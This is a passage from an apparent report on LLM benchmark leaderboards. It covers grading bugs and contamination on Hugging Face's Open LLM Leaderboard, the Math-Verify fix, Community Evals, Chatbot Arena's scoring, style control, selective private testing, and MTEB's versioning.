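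The user Weyaxi was the first to raise the GSM8K correction in public, asking in *About GSM8K Scores* whether an update was under way because some models' scores were rising sharply. A maintainer confirmed that a bug had given about 150 models much lower scores than they deserved and that the team had rerun GSM8K on them, and promised to tell everyone when the work was complete. Rerunning the models was a thorough correction, but the team did not disclose it until Weyaxi asked, and a comparison between two models might have mixed old and new results.

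The DROP scores looked odd from the start because most models got less than 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP traces the low scores to two faults.

The first was in normalisation, the step that puts two answers into a common form before comparing them. In one case the correct answer was 10. The model wrote "10", left a blank line and went on to write a new passage about a census. The grader then did the following:

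1. It split the text into words at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars, but not at line breaks. The "10" therefore stayed attached to the next word, "Passage:".
2. It removed the punctuation, in this case the colon.
3. It converted numbers to a standard form. The "10" in the answer key became "10.0". The model's "10" was still attached to "Passage", so the grader did not recognise it as a number and left it alone.
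4. It removed the line breaks, which finally separated "10" from "passage".
5. It compared the model's words with the key. The model had "10", the key had "10.0", and the model scored zero.

The second fault was that the harness stopped each model's output at the first full stop, so it cut off an answer of 12.25 after 12. The team behind Zeno, a tool for inspecting model outputs, looked at five models and found that none had got a single decimal answer right. The rule also penalised models for following the prompt well. The worked examples showed a passage, a question and an answer, followed by the next passage. Good models imitated this format, so after answering correctly they continued with an invented passage until they reached a full stop.

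The extra words lowered scores because DROP uses F1, which rises when a model's text includes words from the correct answer and falls when it includes others. In the census example, the grader counted seven different words in the model's text. Even if it had matched the 10, one correct word out of seven would have given an ordinary F1 score of 2 × (1/7) / (1/7 + 1), or 25 out of 100.

Users found part of the problem independently. Commenting on the autumn announcement, binhtang described the stopping rule and quoted an answer from the model Mistral 7B that began with the correct number and continued into a passage about basketball. The maintainers replied that they had been investigating for weeks and that the stopping rule was not the only fault.

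They first re-graded the saved answers, cutting each one at the first line break, and the DROP scores then agreed well with the other tests. But re-grading could not complete answers that had been cut off while the model was writing them. In about 10% of cases, the correct answer was a decimal and the model had started it correctly. Many other answers ended in a number that the harness might have cut short. Hugging Face estimated that more than half of the examples would need a new run. It had originally put the GPU time for the autumn update at one year (the equivalent of running one AI chip for a year), but now put it at eight years, much of it for DROP.

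EleutherAI's harness had followed DROP's official scoring code closely, so fixing the problem meant designing a new way to score the test. Hugging Face removed DROP after about three weeks and asked for volunteers to help. The removal also weakened the autumn announcement's findings about which models had moved, because DROP was one of the three new tests those findings were based on.

### Contamination and version 2

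In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's tests and gave three reasons. Models had reached human level on several of the old tests, so those tests no longer distinguished the best models from the others. Some tests contained errors, including wrong answers in MMLU's answer key. Some newer models also showed signs of contamination.

The contamination mainly affected GSM8K and TruthfulQA, whose questions were in some of the datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. Developers share and combine these datasets, so a team could train on test questions without realising it. Many models on the leaderboard were also built from other people's models. Some near the top had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging (combining the weights of several models into one). Contamination in any earlier model could raise the scores of the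 models built from it.

Running every model centrally gave no protection against this, because a model that has memorised an answer will repeat it on anyone's machine. New tests solved the problem only for a while. Hugging Face looked for tests that were generally free of contamination "as of today" and chose six:

- *MMLU-Pro*, a revised and harder MMLU with ten options per question instead of four.
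- *GPQA*, science questions that experts wrote to be difficult for outsiders.
- *MuSR*, long puzzles such as murder mysteries.
- *MATH*, competition problems in mathematics, of which the leaderboard kept only the hardest level.
- *IFEval*, which checks whether a model follows formatting instructions, such as including a certain word.
- *BIG-Bench Hard*, 23 difficult tasks from the BIG-bench collection.

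Users had to request access to GPQA, which reduced the risk of its questions spreading across the web.

The maintainers also changed how they averaged the scores. Guessing earns 50% on a test with two options, 10% on a test with ten, and nothing on a test where the model has to write out the solution. Version 2 rescaled each score so that guessing counted as 0 and a perfect result as 100:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score),

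with anything below the guessing score counted as 0.

Hugging Face's example compares two models on two tests. On a test with two options per question, where guessing would score about 50, model A scores 52 and model B scores 40. On a test with written answers, A scores 0 and B scores 10. The raw averages are 26 for A and 25 for B, so A ranks first because of a score barely better than guessing. Normalisation changes A's 52 to 4 and B's 40 to 0, which gives averages of 2 for A and 5 for B. (Hugging Face's post gives slightly different figures for the intermediate steps but reaches the same order.)

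Normalisation made the published scores harder to check. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user reported 18.61 on MMLU-Pro for Llama-2-7B, against a published 9.57. The 18.61 is the raw score, which the normalisation formula converts to 9.57. The user also got 18.48 on IFEval, against a published 25.19. Normalisation can't explain that difference, because IFEval has a guessing score of zero, so the formula leaves its scores unchanged.

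Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first in the new table with an average of 43.02, and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct was second with 36.67. Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, though half of the new top ten held fairly stable positions. The changes in rank don't show how wrong the old ranking was, because Hugging Face changed the tests, the averaging and parts of the harness at the same time.

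Version 1 had clearly ranked one group of models unfairly. Its harness cut off GSM8K answers at the first colon, which hurt models that explained their working. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K for this reason but got respectable scores on the harder problems in MATH.

Hugging Face spent a couple of weeks checking the new tests by hand before the launch. In version 1, it had kept EleutherAI's harness at one release so that all models were tested with the same code. But EleutherAI kept improving the harness, and people who ran the latest release got different results from the leaderboard's. For version 2, Hugging Face and EleutherAI added fixed settings for the leaderboard's tests to the harness and began work on automatic checks that scores stayed the same over time. The old results remained available in an archive.

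Computing time was still scarce, partly because some users submitted many variants of a model at once. Version 2 therefore let users vote on which models to test first and prioritized a list of well-known models chosen by the community and Hugging Face.

### Math-Verify

The hand checks had not settled how to grade MATH. Each worked example in the prompt ended with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct", and the grader searched for an answer in that form. Many models trained for conversation gave their answers in other formats.

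In September 2024, SandInTheDunes pointed out in the discussion *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* that Alibaba's new model had a suspiciously low score in mathematics. Another user had checked the saved answers and found that the grader had counted some correct ones as invalid. The maintainers agreed that these answers were correct but defended the zero marks. They argued that a good model should be able to follow the format of its examples, because people who use models to fill in structured data depend on this. SandInTheDunes replied that real users care about whether the answer is right. The maintainers kept the rule and closed the discussion.

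Their argument has some merit, but it was a poor fit for a column headed "MATH". Readers took the score as a measure of mathematical ability, and IFEval already tested whether models followed formatting instructions. A model could lose marks for its style of answer on a test that was supposed to measure mathematics.

Five months later, in Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the maintainers instead attributed the rejected answers to a fault in the grader. They replaced it with Math-Verify, a program they had written for the purpose. The old grader searched for the fixed sentence, converted the answer into a mathematical expression and compared that expression with the answer key, and each step could fail.

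| Case | Old grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| The model ends with "the sum of the infinite geometric series is 7/9" | finds no answer | reads 7/9 |
| The model gives 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 in the required sentence | reads 0 | reads the whole equation |
| The model gives (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | finds no answer | reads two intervals |
| 1/3 against 0.333333 | different | equal |
| *k* = 1 against 1 | different | equal |

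Math-Verify recognises answers in many phrasings and notations, including boxed final answers. It then converts each answer into the appropriate mathematical object, such as a number, equation, interval, set or matrix. When comparing answers, it evaluates expressions, allows for rounding, ignores a variable name before a value, and applies rules for comparing sets and matrices.

Hugging Face used the new program to score all 3,751 models submitted since version 2 opened. The average model got credit for 61 more of the 1,324 problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points. Algebra scores rose by 8.27 points on average, and a few models gained almost 90 points on an algebra section. The Qwen models more than doubled their math scores. DeepSeek's models, which usually put their answers in a box that the old grader couldn't read, almost tripled theirs.

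The old grader had lowered the scores of some model families far more than others, so the correction changed the rankings as well as the scores. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places in the mathematics ranking, with Qwen derivatives just below them. The top four models overall kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more. The leaderboard had thousands of entries, so a few points on one of its six tests could separate hundreds of models.

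A commenter under the post said he had reported the Qwen problem long before. Hugging Face said the fix required changing three lines of code. Users had supplied the evidence, and anyone could inspect the saved answers, but for months the maintainers had treated the problem as a matter of policy.

The corrected scores were also hard to reproduce. In the forum thread *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran the latest harness on AceMath-1.5B-Instruct, a small relative of the new leaders, and could not reach the listed score. The model scored about 30% overall, ranging from 10% in intermediate algebra to 54% in algebra. The user asked for the exact version and settings used for the leaderboard. The user's output shows prompts with four worked examples, whereas Hugging Face's post had described five, though this may not explain the lower score. The only person who replied guessed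 that there had been a glitch.

### Retirement

On 14 March 2025, four weeks after the Math-Verify post, a Hugging Face employee with the username burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". He recommended several replacements, including Chatbot Arena for general comparisons and separate leaderboards for image-reading models and for agents. He argued that sharing the work among many groups was more sustainable than having one company evaluate every model.

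Hugging Face had good reason to want others to share the work of evaluating models. It was paying to run thousands of models that few people used, on tests that would become outdated as the first set had, and any fault in the grader could affect every model's score.

One user objected strongly in the replies, writing that the suggested replacements mostly listed models from large providers, while the Open LLM Leaderboard had accepted models from anyone. Independent developers now had nowhere to compare their work with others' on equal terms. Specialised leaderboards could help people choose a model, but they did not offer small developers the same free, uniform testing.

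### Scores on the models' own pages

Hugging Face's next system left the testing to others. The company's *Community Evals* (4 February 2026) presented the system as an alternative to "black-box leaderboards". According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), the company also wanted to address the inconsistent scores that papers, model pages and evaluation sites gave for the same model.

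Each model on Hugging Face has its own page and a folder of files. Under the new system, the folder can include a small file with the model's score on a benchmark. The benchmark also has a page, which collects and ranks the scores from all these files. The benchmark's settings file, written in the format of the open-source evaluation framework Inspect, describes how to run the test.

Anyone can propose a score for any model. The system's documentation, Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, explains that the proposal has a "community" label while it is open. A "verified" label requires a cryptographic token showing that the evaluation ran with Inspect on Hugging Face's computing service. The only required fields in the submitted file are the benchmark's name, the task and the score. The version of the test data, a link to the evidence and notes on the setup are optional.

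The site keeps a record of every change to the files, with its date and author. The Open LLM Leaderboard had no such public record when the GSM8K scores changed. But the new system also gives model developers new control over scores. According to a later version of Hugging Face's documentation, they can remove a disputed score by closing the proposal, and they can also hide results for their own models. An outsider who finds that a model performs worse than advertised can therefore keep that finding on the leaderboard only if the developer allows it.

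The system started with a handful of benchmarks, and OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* (2026) listed 11 within weeks. By October 2026 there were 49, of which 44 had results. That month VIDRAFT, a South Korean AI company, went through all 1,108 rows of results and found that none carried the "verified" label, according to Blanco's *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (2026).

VIDRAFT's own models held first place on 11 of the 44 leaderboards, so it was not a neutral auditor. On its website, VIDRAFT (2026) calls the exercise a self-audit, not a third-party verification. None of its own first places was verified either. Anyone can repeat the count using the public interface described in Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*, which returns every row with its "verified" field.

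The missing label means only that nobody has used the one method the system recognises to show how the scores were produced. The scores may still be correct. The optional notes could have provided some of this information, but Blanco reports that 16 of the 44 leading entries had none.

The notes can be important for interpreting a score. VIDRAFT's model scored a perfect 100 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, by answering each problem 16 times and submitting the most common answer. Its average over single attempts was 98.75%. The company also led on MMLU-Pro by 0.12 points, but the standard error of the difference was about 0.42. By November, VIDRAFT's website was advertising 16 first places on "Hugging Face official benchmark leaderboards". "Official" means that Hugging Face approves the benchmarks, which does not guarantee that the scores are accurate.

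## 2023 to 2026: Chatbot Arena and selective reporting

When Hugging Face closed its leaderboard, it recommended Chatbot Arena as the replacement for general comparisons. Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes and has no answer key. LMSYS, a research group with members from several universities, opened the site in May 2023. The maintainers later renamed themselves LMArena, and they and the site are now called Arena. By early 2025 they had collected about three million votes.

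On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any question and sees two answers side by side, without the names of the models that wrote them. The visitor then picks the better answer or declares a tie. New questions arrive every day, so developers can't simply memorise a fixed test, and because visitors judge the answers, nobody has to write a program that recognises correct ones. The site largely avoided the contamination and faulty graders that had troubled the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its problems came from what voters like and from developers' freedom to choose which of their models' scores became public.

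### From votes to a score

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Since December 2023 the maintainers have used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports. It gives each AI model *i* a strength, β*ᵢ*, and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(β*ⱼ* − β*ᵢ*)).

A logistic regression finds the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the regression puts A above C even if the two have never met. The published score is a rescaled strength, 1000 + (400/ln 10) × β, so for two scores R*ᵢ* and R*ⱼ* the formula becomes

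P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R*ⱼ* − R*ᵢ*)/400)).

The predicted share of votes between two models depends only on the gap between their scores. In October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* with 1451 points, and a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o was fifth with 1440. With an 11-point gap, voters would prefer Gemini's answer 51.6% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−11/400)) = 0.516). A 100-point gap would raise this to 64%.

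Each score has a 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in who votes and what they ask. If the site could repeat the voting many times under the same conditions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that unlimited voting would produce. For evenly matched models, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) approximates the standard error after *n* votes as 347/√*n* points. With 3,000 votes that is 6.3 points, and the interval extends about 12 points each way. The approximation fits recent scores well. For example, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page, which tracks the leaderboard, gives Gemini 4 Carbon an interval of 9.4 points each way after 4,403 votes in October 2026, and the formula gives 10.3.

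The intervals also affect the ranks. Four models shared first place in the October 2025 list, although their scores ranged from 1441 to 1451. Arena later began giving each model a unique rank based only on its score, along with a "rank spread" that shows the uncertainty. The best rank in a model's spread is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

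A few dozen votes can change the order of the scores at the top. If a model and its opponents are evenly matched, turning one of its losses into a win raises its score by about 695/*n* points, where *n* is its number of votes. In the October 2025 list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 6,312 votes and was six points behind the leader. Turning about 55 losses into wins, less than 1% of its votes, would have closed that gap. Singh and colleagues also cite several studies that found the rankings vulnerable to dishonest voting, which the maintainers try to limit by filtering out suspicious votes.

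### Long answers and style control

In 2024 users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked level with much larger ones, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. That August the maintainers published LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which attributed these rankings to voters' preference for long answers and, to a lesser extent, answers with lists, headings and bold type.

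The maintainers responded with style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry regression for the differences between the two answers in each vote: length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The regression estimates how strongly each difference sways voters, along with the strength of every model. A model's strength then indicates how often it would win if both answers had the same style.

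Each difference is divided by the sum of the two values before it enters the regression. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020, or 0.02).

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers.

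The table shows how style control changed some of the ranks, both for all questions and for a subset of hard ones.

| Model | All questions: before | All questions: after | Hard questions: before | Hard questions: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
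| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

The two small models dropped the most and Claude 3 Opus gained the most. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its own results the model was still sixth overall and only one place higher on hard questions.

Style control can also unfairly lower a model's score. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the regression can't separate the effect of length on the vote from the effect of quality. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

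At first, users had to switch style control on, and they still did in April 2025. It seems to have become the default by 26 August 2025. On that date, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the maintainers made an exception for their Search leaderboard and went back to ranking it without style control, because style affected votes differently there.

The maintainers used the same technique again in May 2026, when they began to count votes from ordinary chats that they had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias and announced the change. Scale AI's rival leaderboard also corrects for length and formatting, as well as loading time, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*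 (2025).

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its second place on Chatbot Arena. Testers soon found that the model did much worse elsewhere. Meta acknowledged using an "experimental chat version" for the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The ranked variant was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The downloadable model was Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*. LMArena also tested the released model, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

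LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental variant's comparisons for the public to inspect. In them, the variant gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it was updating its policies to prevent similar confusion.

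The drop from second to 32nd may have been less severe than it sounds, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores. Style control would not have revealed the full difference, since it lowered the experimental variant only to fifth. The control's four terms did not cover emoticons or tone, and the two models may also have differed in substance.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. He blamed the models' uneven quality on services that were still adjusting their software to them. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun's account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial,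 because a team can choose a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on test sets.

The votes in this case were real, but most readers thought they were for the model they could download. LMArena shared responsibility for the confusion. It had listed a variant that Meta had not released, though it later wrote that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models.

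### Private tests before a release

Three weeks after the Maverick episode, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that the experimental variant had been one of many. Its authors came from Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Chatbot Arena, and from universities including Princeton and Stanford. The project began when the Cohere researchers noticed that one of their models appeared in few comparisons. The paper combined data on two million comparisons, covering 243 public models from 42 providers.

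LMArena's published data left out unreleased models, so Singh and colleagues looked for them on the site. From January to March 2025, their program opened about 150 comparisons a day, 5,864 in total, and asked the models to identify themselves. LMArena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so these comparisons should not have affected the rankings.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 64 unreleased models from ten providers and 14 more whose provider it could not identify. Meta had 27 in the weeks before Llama 4, plus another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. The paper found none from academic labs. The attributions are approximate because they rely on the models' own answers about who made them, which are sometimes wrong. Several of LMArena's own test systems, for example, identified themselves as ChatGPT.

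A provider could test many variants, see their scores privately and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena rejected the charge in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more variants because they developed more models. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

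Cohere's researchers submitted several of the nine models specifically to measure the effect of private testing, and they say Cohere had never tested a private variant before. The count therefore doesn't show that Cohere knew about the practice earlier. LMArena promised to state explicitly that every provider could test several variants, which suggests its published rules had not made this clear. Private testing was public knowledge, but some providers may not have realised how much of it they could do.

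### How much the best of 27 gains

Private testing revived the ImageNet organisers' concern of 2015, that a developer could gain by luck from choosing the best of many scores.

Suppose a developer tests ten identical variants, each with about 1,200 votes, so that the standard error of each score is 10 points. The scores will scatter around the same true value. With normally distributed errors, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The best variant will therefore score about 15 points too high. For 27 variants the figure is 2.0 standard errors, or 20 points. (The formula that Singh and colleagues use, σ√(2 ln *N*) for *N* variants with standard error σ, gives 21 and 26 points, but it is an upper bound.)

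A 20-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of votes, but it can move a model up many places in the ranking. In October 2025, the top five models were within 11 points of each other.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points each way, overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, as expected for two copies of the same model, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the chance difference.

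They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The two confidence intervals also overlapped slightly, but the 38-point gap was about 2.2 times its standard error, so overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference between two models.

In practice a developer's variants differ from one another. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error from voting is still 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points. Real differences account for 400/500, or 80%, of the variance, so on average 20% of the winner's lead over a typical variant is luck.

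| Variants tested | Identical variants: points due to luck | Differing variants: lead over the average variant | Part of that lead due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 34.4 | 6.9 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 44.7 | 8.9 |

New votes remove the part of the winner's lead that is due to luck, but the real part remains. If the site scored the winner only on votes cast after its selection, the expected error would immediately be zero. If the old votes still count, the error shrinks in proportion to their share of the total. With ten identical variants, the 15-point error falls to about 8 points after another 1,200 votes and to about 6 after 2,000.

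Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as bias, so they conclude that it never disappears if the variants differ. LMArena counts the real part of the lead as a benefit, because the test helped the developer find a better model. LMArena's view makes sense if the question is how well the released model does with the site's voters. But the ranking is a poor guide to which company makes better models if one company has had 27 attempts and another only one. It also doesn't show whether the chosen variant is better at anything other than winning votes.

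The two sides also gave very different estimates of the gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. (A summary in the paper still gives 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match the main text.) LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 identical variants with that many votes each.

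The estimates differ mainly because each side makes a different assumption about how much the variants vary. The private scores of Meta's 27 variants would help settle the question, but neither Meta nor LMArena has published them.

### Unequal votes and data

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies' models appeared much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI were in about 34% of the sampled comparisons, whereas Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. These peaks exaggerate the usual difference. OpenAI's peak was 34 of 100 sampled comparisons on the day after the date in the model's name. The highest share among many small daily samples tends to be too high, as does the highest score among many variants.

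LMArena said it deliberately showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give visitors a better experience. This also affected access to data, because every comparison sends a visitor's question to two models, and companies that serve their own models can keep the questions. Singh and colleagues reported that others could request only 20% of the data involving their models, and estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%.

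LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models' share and put it at 40.9%. The figures differed mostly because the lower one covered only fully open-source models, not those such as Llama, whose weights are public under more restrictive licences. In the revised paper, the two groups together have 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The data could help a developer because visitors often repeat questions. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much training on such data might help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of instruction data, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the data coming from the Arena.

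They tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge as measured by MMLU did not improve. LMArena objected that the experiment showed nothing about human votes on Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge. Singh and colleagues pointed to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the Arena rankings. That correlation came from comparing existing models, though, and might not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with similar questions, but it can't show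 how many points a model would gain on the leaderboard.

### Retired models

LMArena regularly stops showing older models to voters. In early 2025, its code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten comparisons or fewer from 3 March to 23 April. They called these models "silently deprecated" because the site had almost stopped testing them without announcing it. Including official retirements, the site had dropped 87.8% of models with open weights, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones.

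Retiring models can distort the ranking because the mix of questions changes over time. For example, questions in Russian rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model retired in 2023 keeps a score based on the older mix, and its old results still affect the scores of the models it faced.

The researchers illustrated this with a simulation of four models, A to D, and two kinds of question. B beat D 90% of the time on the first kind and only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 comparisons mostly used the first kind of question, and the next 1,000 mostly used the second. When the researchers removed D halfway through, B's early wins still counted, but B was rarely compared with D on the questions where D was stronger. B and C finished higher than they did when all four models stayed, and A and D finished lower.

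A second simulation showed that ranks also become unreliable if retiring models leaves too few links between groups of models. Both simulations used invented models, so they show that the problem can occur but don't measure its effect on the real leaderboard.

In its reply, LMArena did not dispute the count of 205. It promised to explain its retirement rules better and to mark retired models clearly. In July 2025 it also began giving more weight to votes on pairs of models that had been compared less often. This compensates for unequal numbers of votes, but it can't show how a retired model would have done on newer questions.

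### The rules in late 2026

The table compares the five recommendations from Singh and colleagues with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as they stood in late October 2026.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score and allow no withdrawals | Developers see their private scores and can withdraw unreleased models |
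| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such quota |
| Choose comparisons that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | A public list of models no longer shown in comparisons |

Developers can therefore still try many variants and publish only one. Each unreleased model appears under its own anonymous label until it has at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it. Unreleased models may take part in up to 80% of comparisons. But once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

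The main safeguard against lucky selection is a "preliminary" label, which LMArena introduced on 18 September 2025. If a developer tests a model anonymously before releasing it, the model's score has this label until the model has collected "enough fresh votes". LMArena originally planned to require 2,000 fresh votes, but only if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The rule it adopted covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

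Other rules address the problem behind the Maverick episode. To have a model listed at launch, before its general release, a developer must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions will be identical. It must also publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs.

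Arena has continued to change its rules. The 30 April version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed a developer to choose the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each question) for a public model. It also stated that new and leading models might appear more often. The October version mentions neither, though it still allows adjustments for "overall user experience".

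Arena now announces many changes to its leaderboards in a changelog that goes back to July 2025. It covers new models and changes to the scoring method and data filters. Arena explains very little in some entries. On 12 July 2026, for example, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, and did not say why in the entry.

LMArena has weakened its commitment to release data. In mid-2025, it promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, so that others could reproduce it. In both 2026 versions of the policy, LMArena promises only "a fraction" of the data but still claims that anyone can audit the leaderboard with it.

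Arena also publishes its score tables as a dataset on Hugging Face. The dataset can fall behind the website. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti reported that a model from the top ten was missing, and an Arena employee added it by hand. Outsiders can use the tables to follow changes in the ranking, but they would need all the votes to reproduce the scores exactly.

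## 2025: versioning every part of the MTEB text-embedding leaderboard

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search systems use these lists to find documents that match a question even when the wording differs. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which began in 2022, measures how well the lists work for searching, sorting texts into categories, grouping similar texts, and related tasks. By 2025, more than 170 people had contributed to it, and it covered over 250 languages.

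MTEB mostly relies on outsiders to run its tests, whereas Arena collects votes on its own site and Hugging Face ran every model on the Open LLM Leaderboard itself. The outsiders use their own computers, at different times and with whatever software version they have installed, so two scores in the same column can come from different data, code or copies of a model.

### Scores that nobody could trace

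At first, model developers reported their own scores. The instructions in *MTEB*, Hugging Face's introduction to the benchmark, were to add results to the metadata of the model's page, and the leaderboard's software collected them from there. According to *Maintaining MTEB*, a 2025 paper by five of the project's developers, it was often unclear which version of a dataset or model a score belonged to and which version of the code had produced it. The maintainers also couldn't be sure that saved results would load or were trustworthy.

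The maintainers found more problems when they replaced the self-reported scores with a central collection of results and tried to reproduce developers' claims. Many embedding models need their input in a particular form. The E5 models, for example, need the word "query:" before a question and "passage:" before a document. Other models use a different prompt for each type of task, and some add the prompt to questions but not to documents. MTEB's harness didn't support all of this. The BGE models, for instance, scored much worse than their developers had reported until the maintainers added support for prefixes. The harness was at fault, but a reader comparing the two sets of scores might have suspected the developers of exaggerating.

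### Four versions behind each score

The maintainers responded by recording a version for each of four things that can change a score.

- *Task.* A task gets a new version when the way of running it changes, for instance when it starts to sample examples so that each category keeps its share. The old task stays available under its old name, with its old scores.
- *Dataset.* Each task names one exact revision of its data, usually on Hugging Face. The maintainers switch to a new revision when they find duplicates or wrong labels. If the correction would change scores, they create a new version of the task as well, and the old scores stay with the old one.
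- *Model.* Each result names a checkpoint, which is one saved state of a model's weights, or a version of a company's online service. A new checkpoint needs a new run and doesn't inherit the old one's scores.
- *Code.* The MTEB package has a three-part number such as 1.38.4. The first part changes when old code will no longer work with the package, the second when the maintainers add tasks or datasets without affecting existing results, and the third for bug fixes and documentation. Old scores stay in the collection with the package version that produced them.

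In an invented example of a correction, two models, Heron and Egret, sort 1,000 shop reviews into positive and negative. Heron gets 620 right and Egret 610. A volunteer then discovers that 120 of the test reviews also appear in the task's training data. Heron got 102 of these right and Egret 72. The maintainers leave the old task unchanged and create a second one with the remaining 880 reviews.
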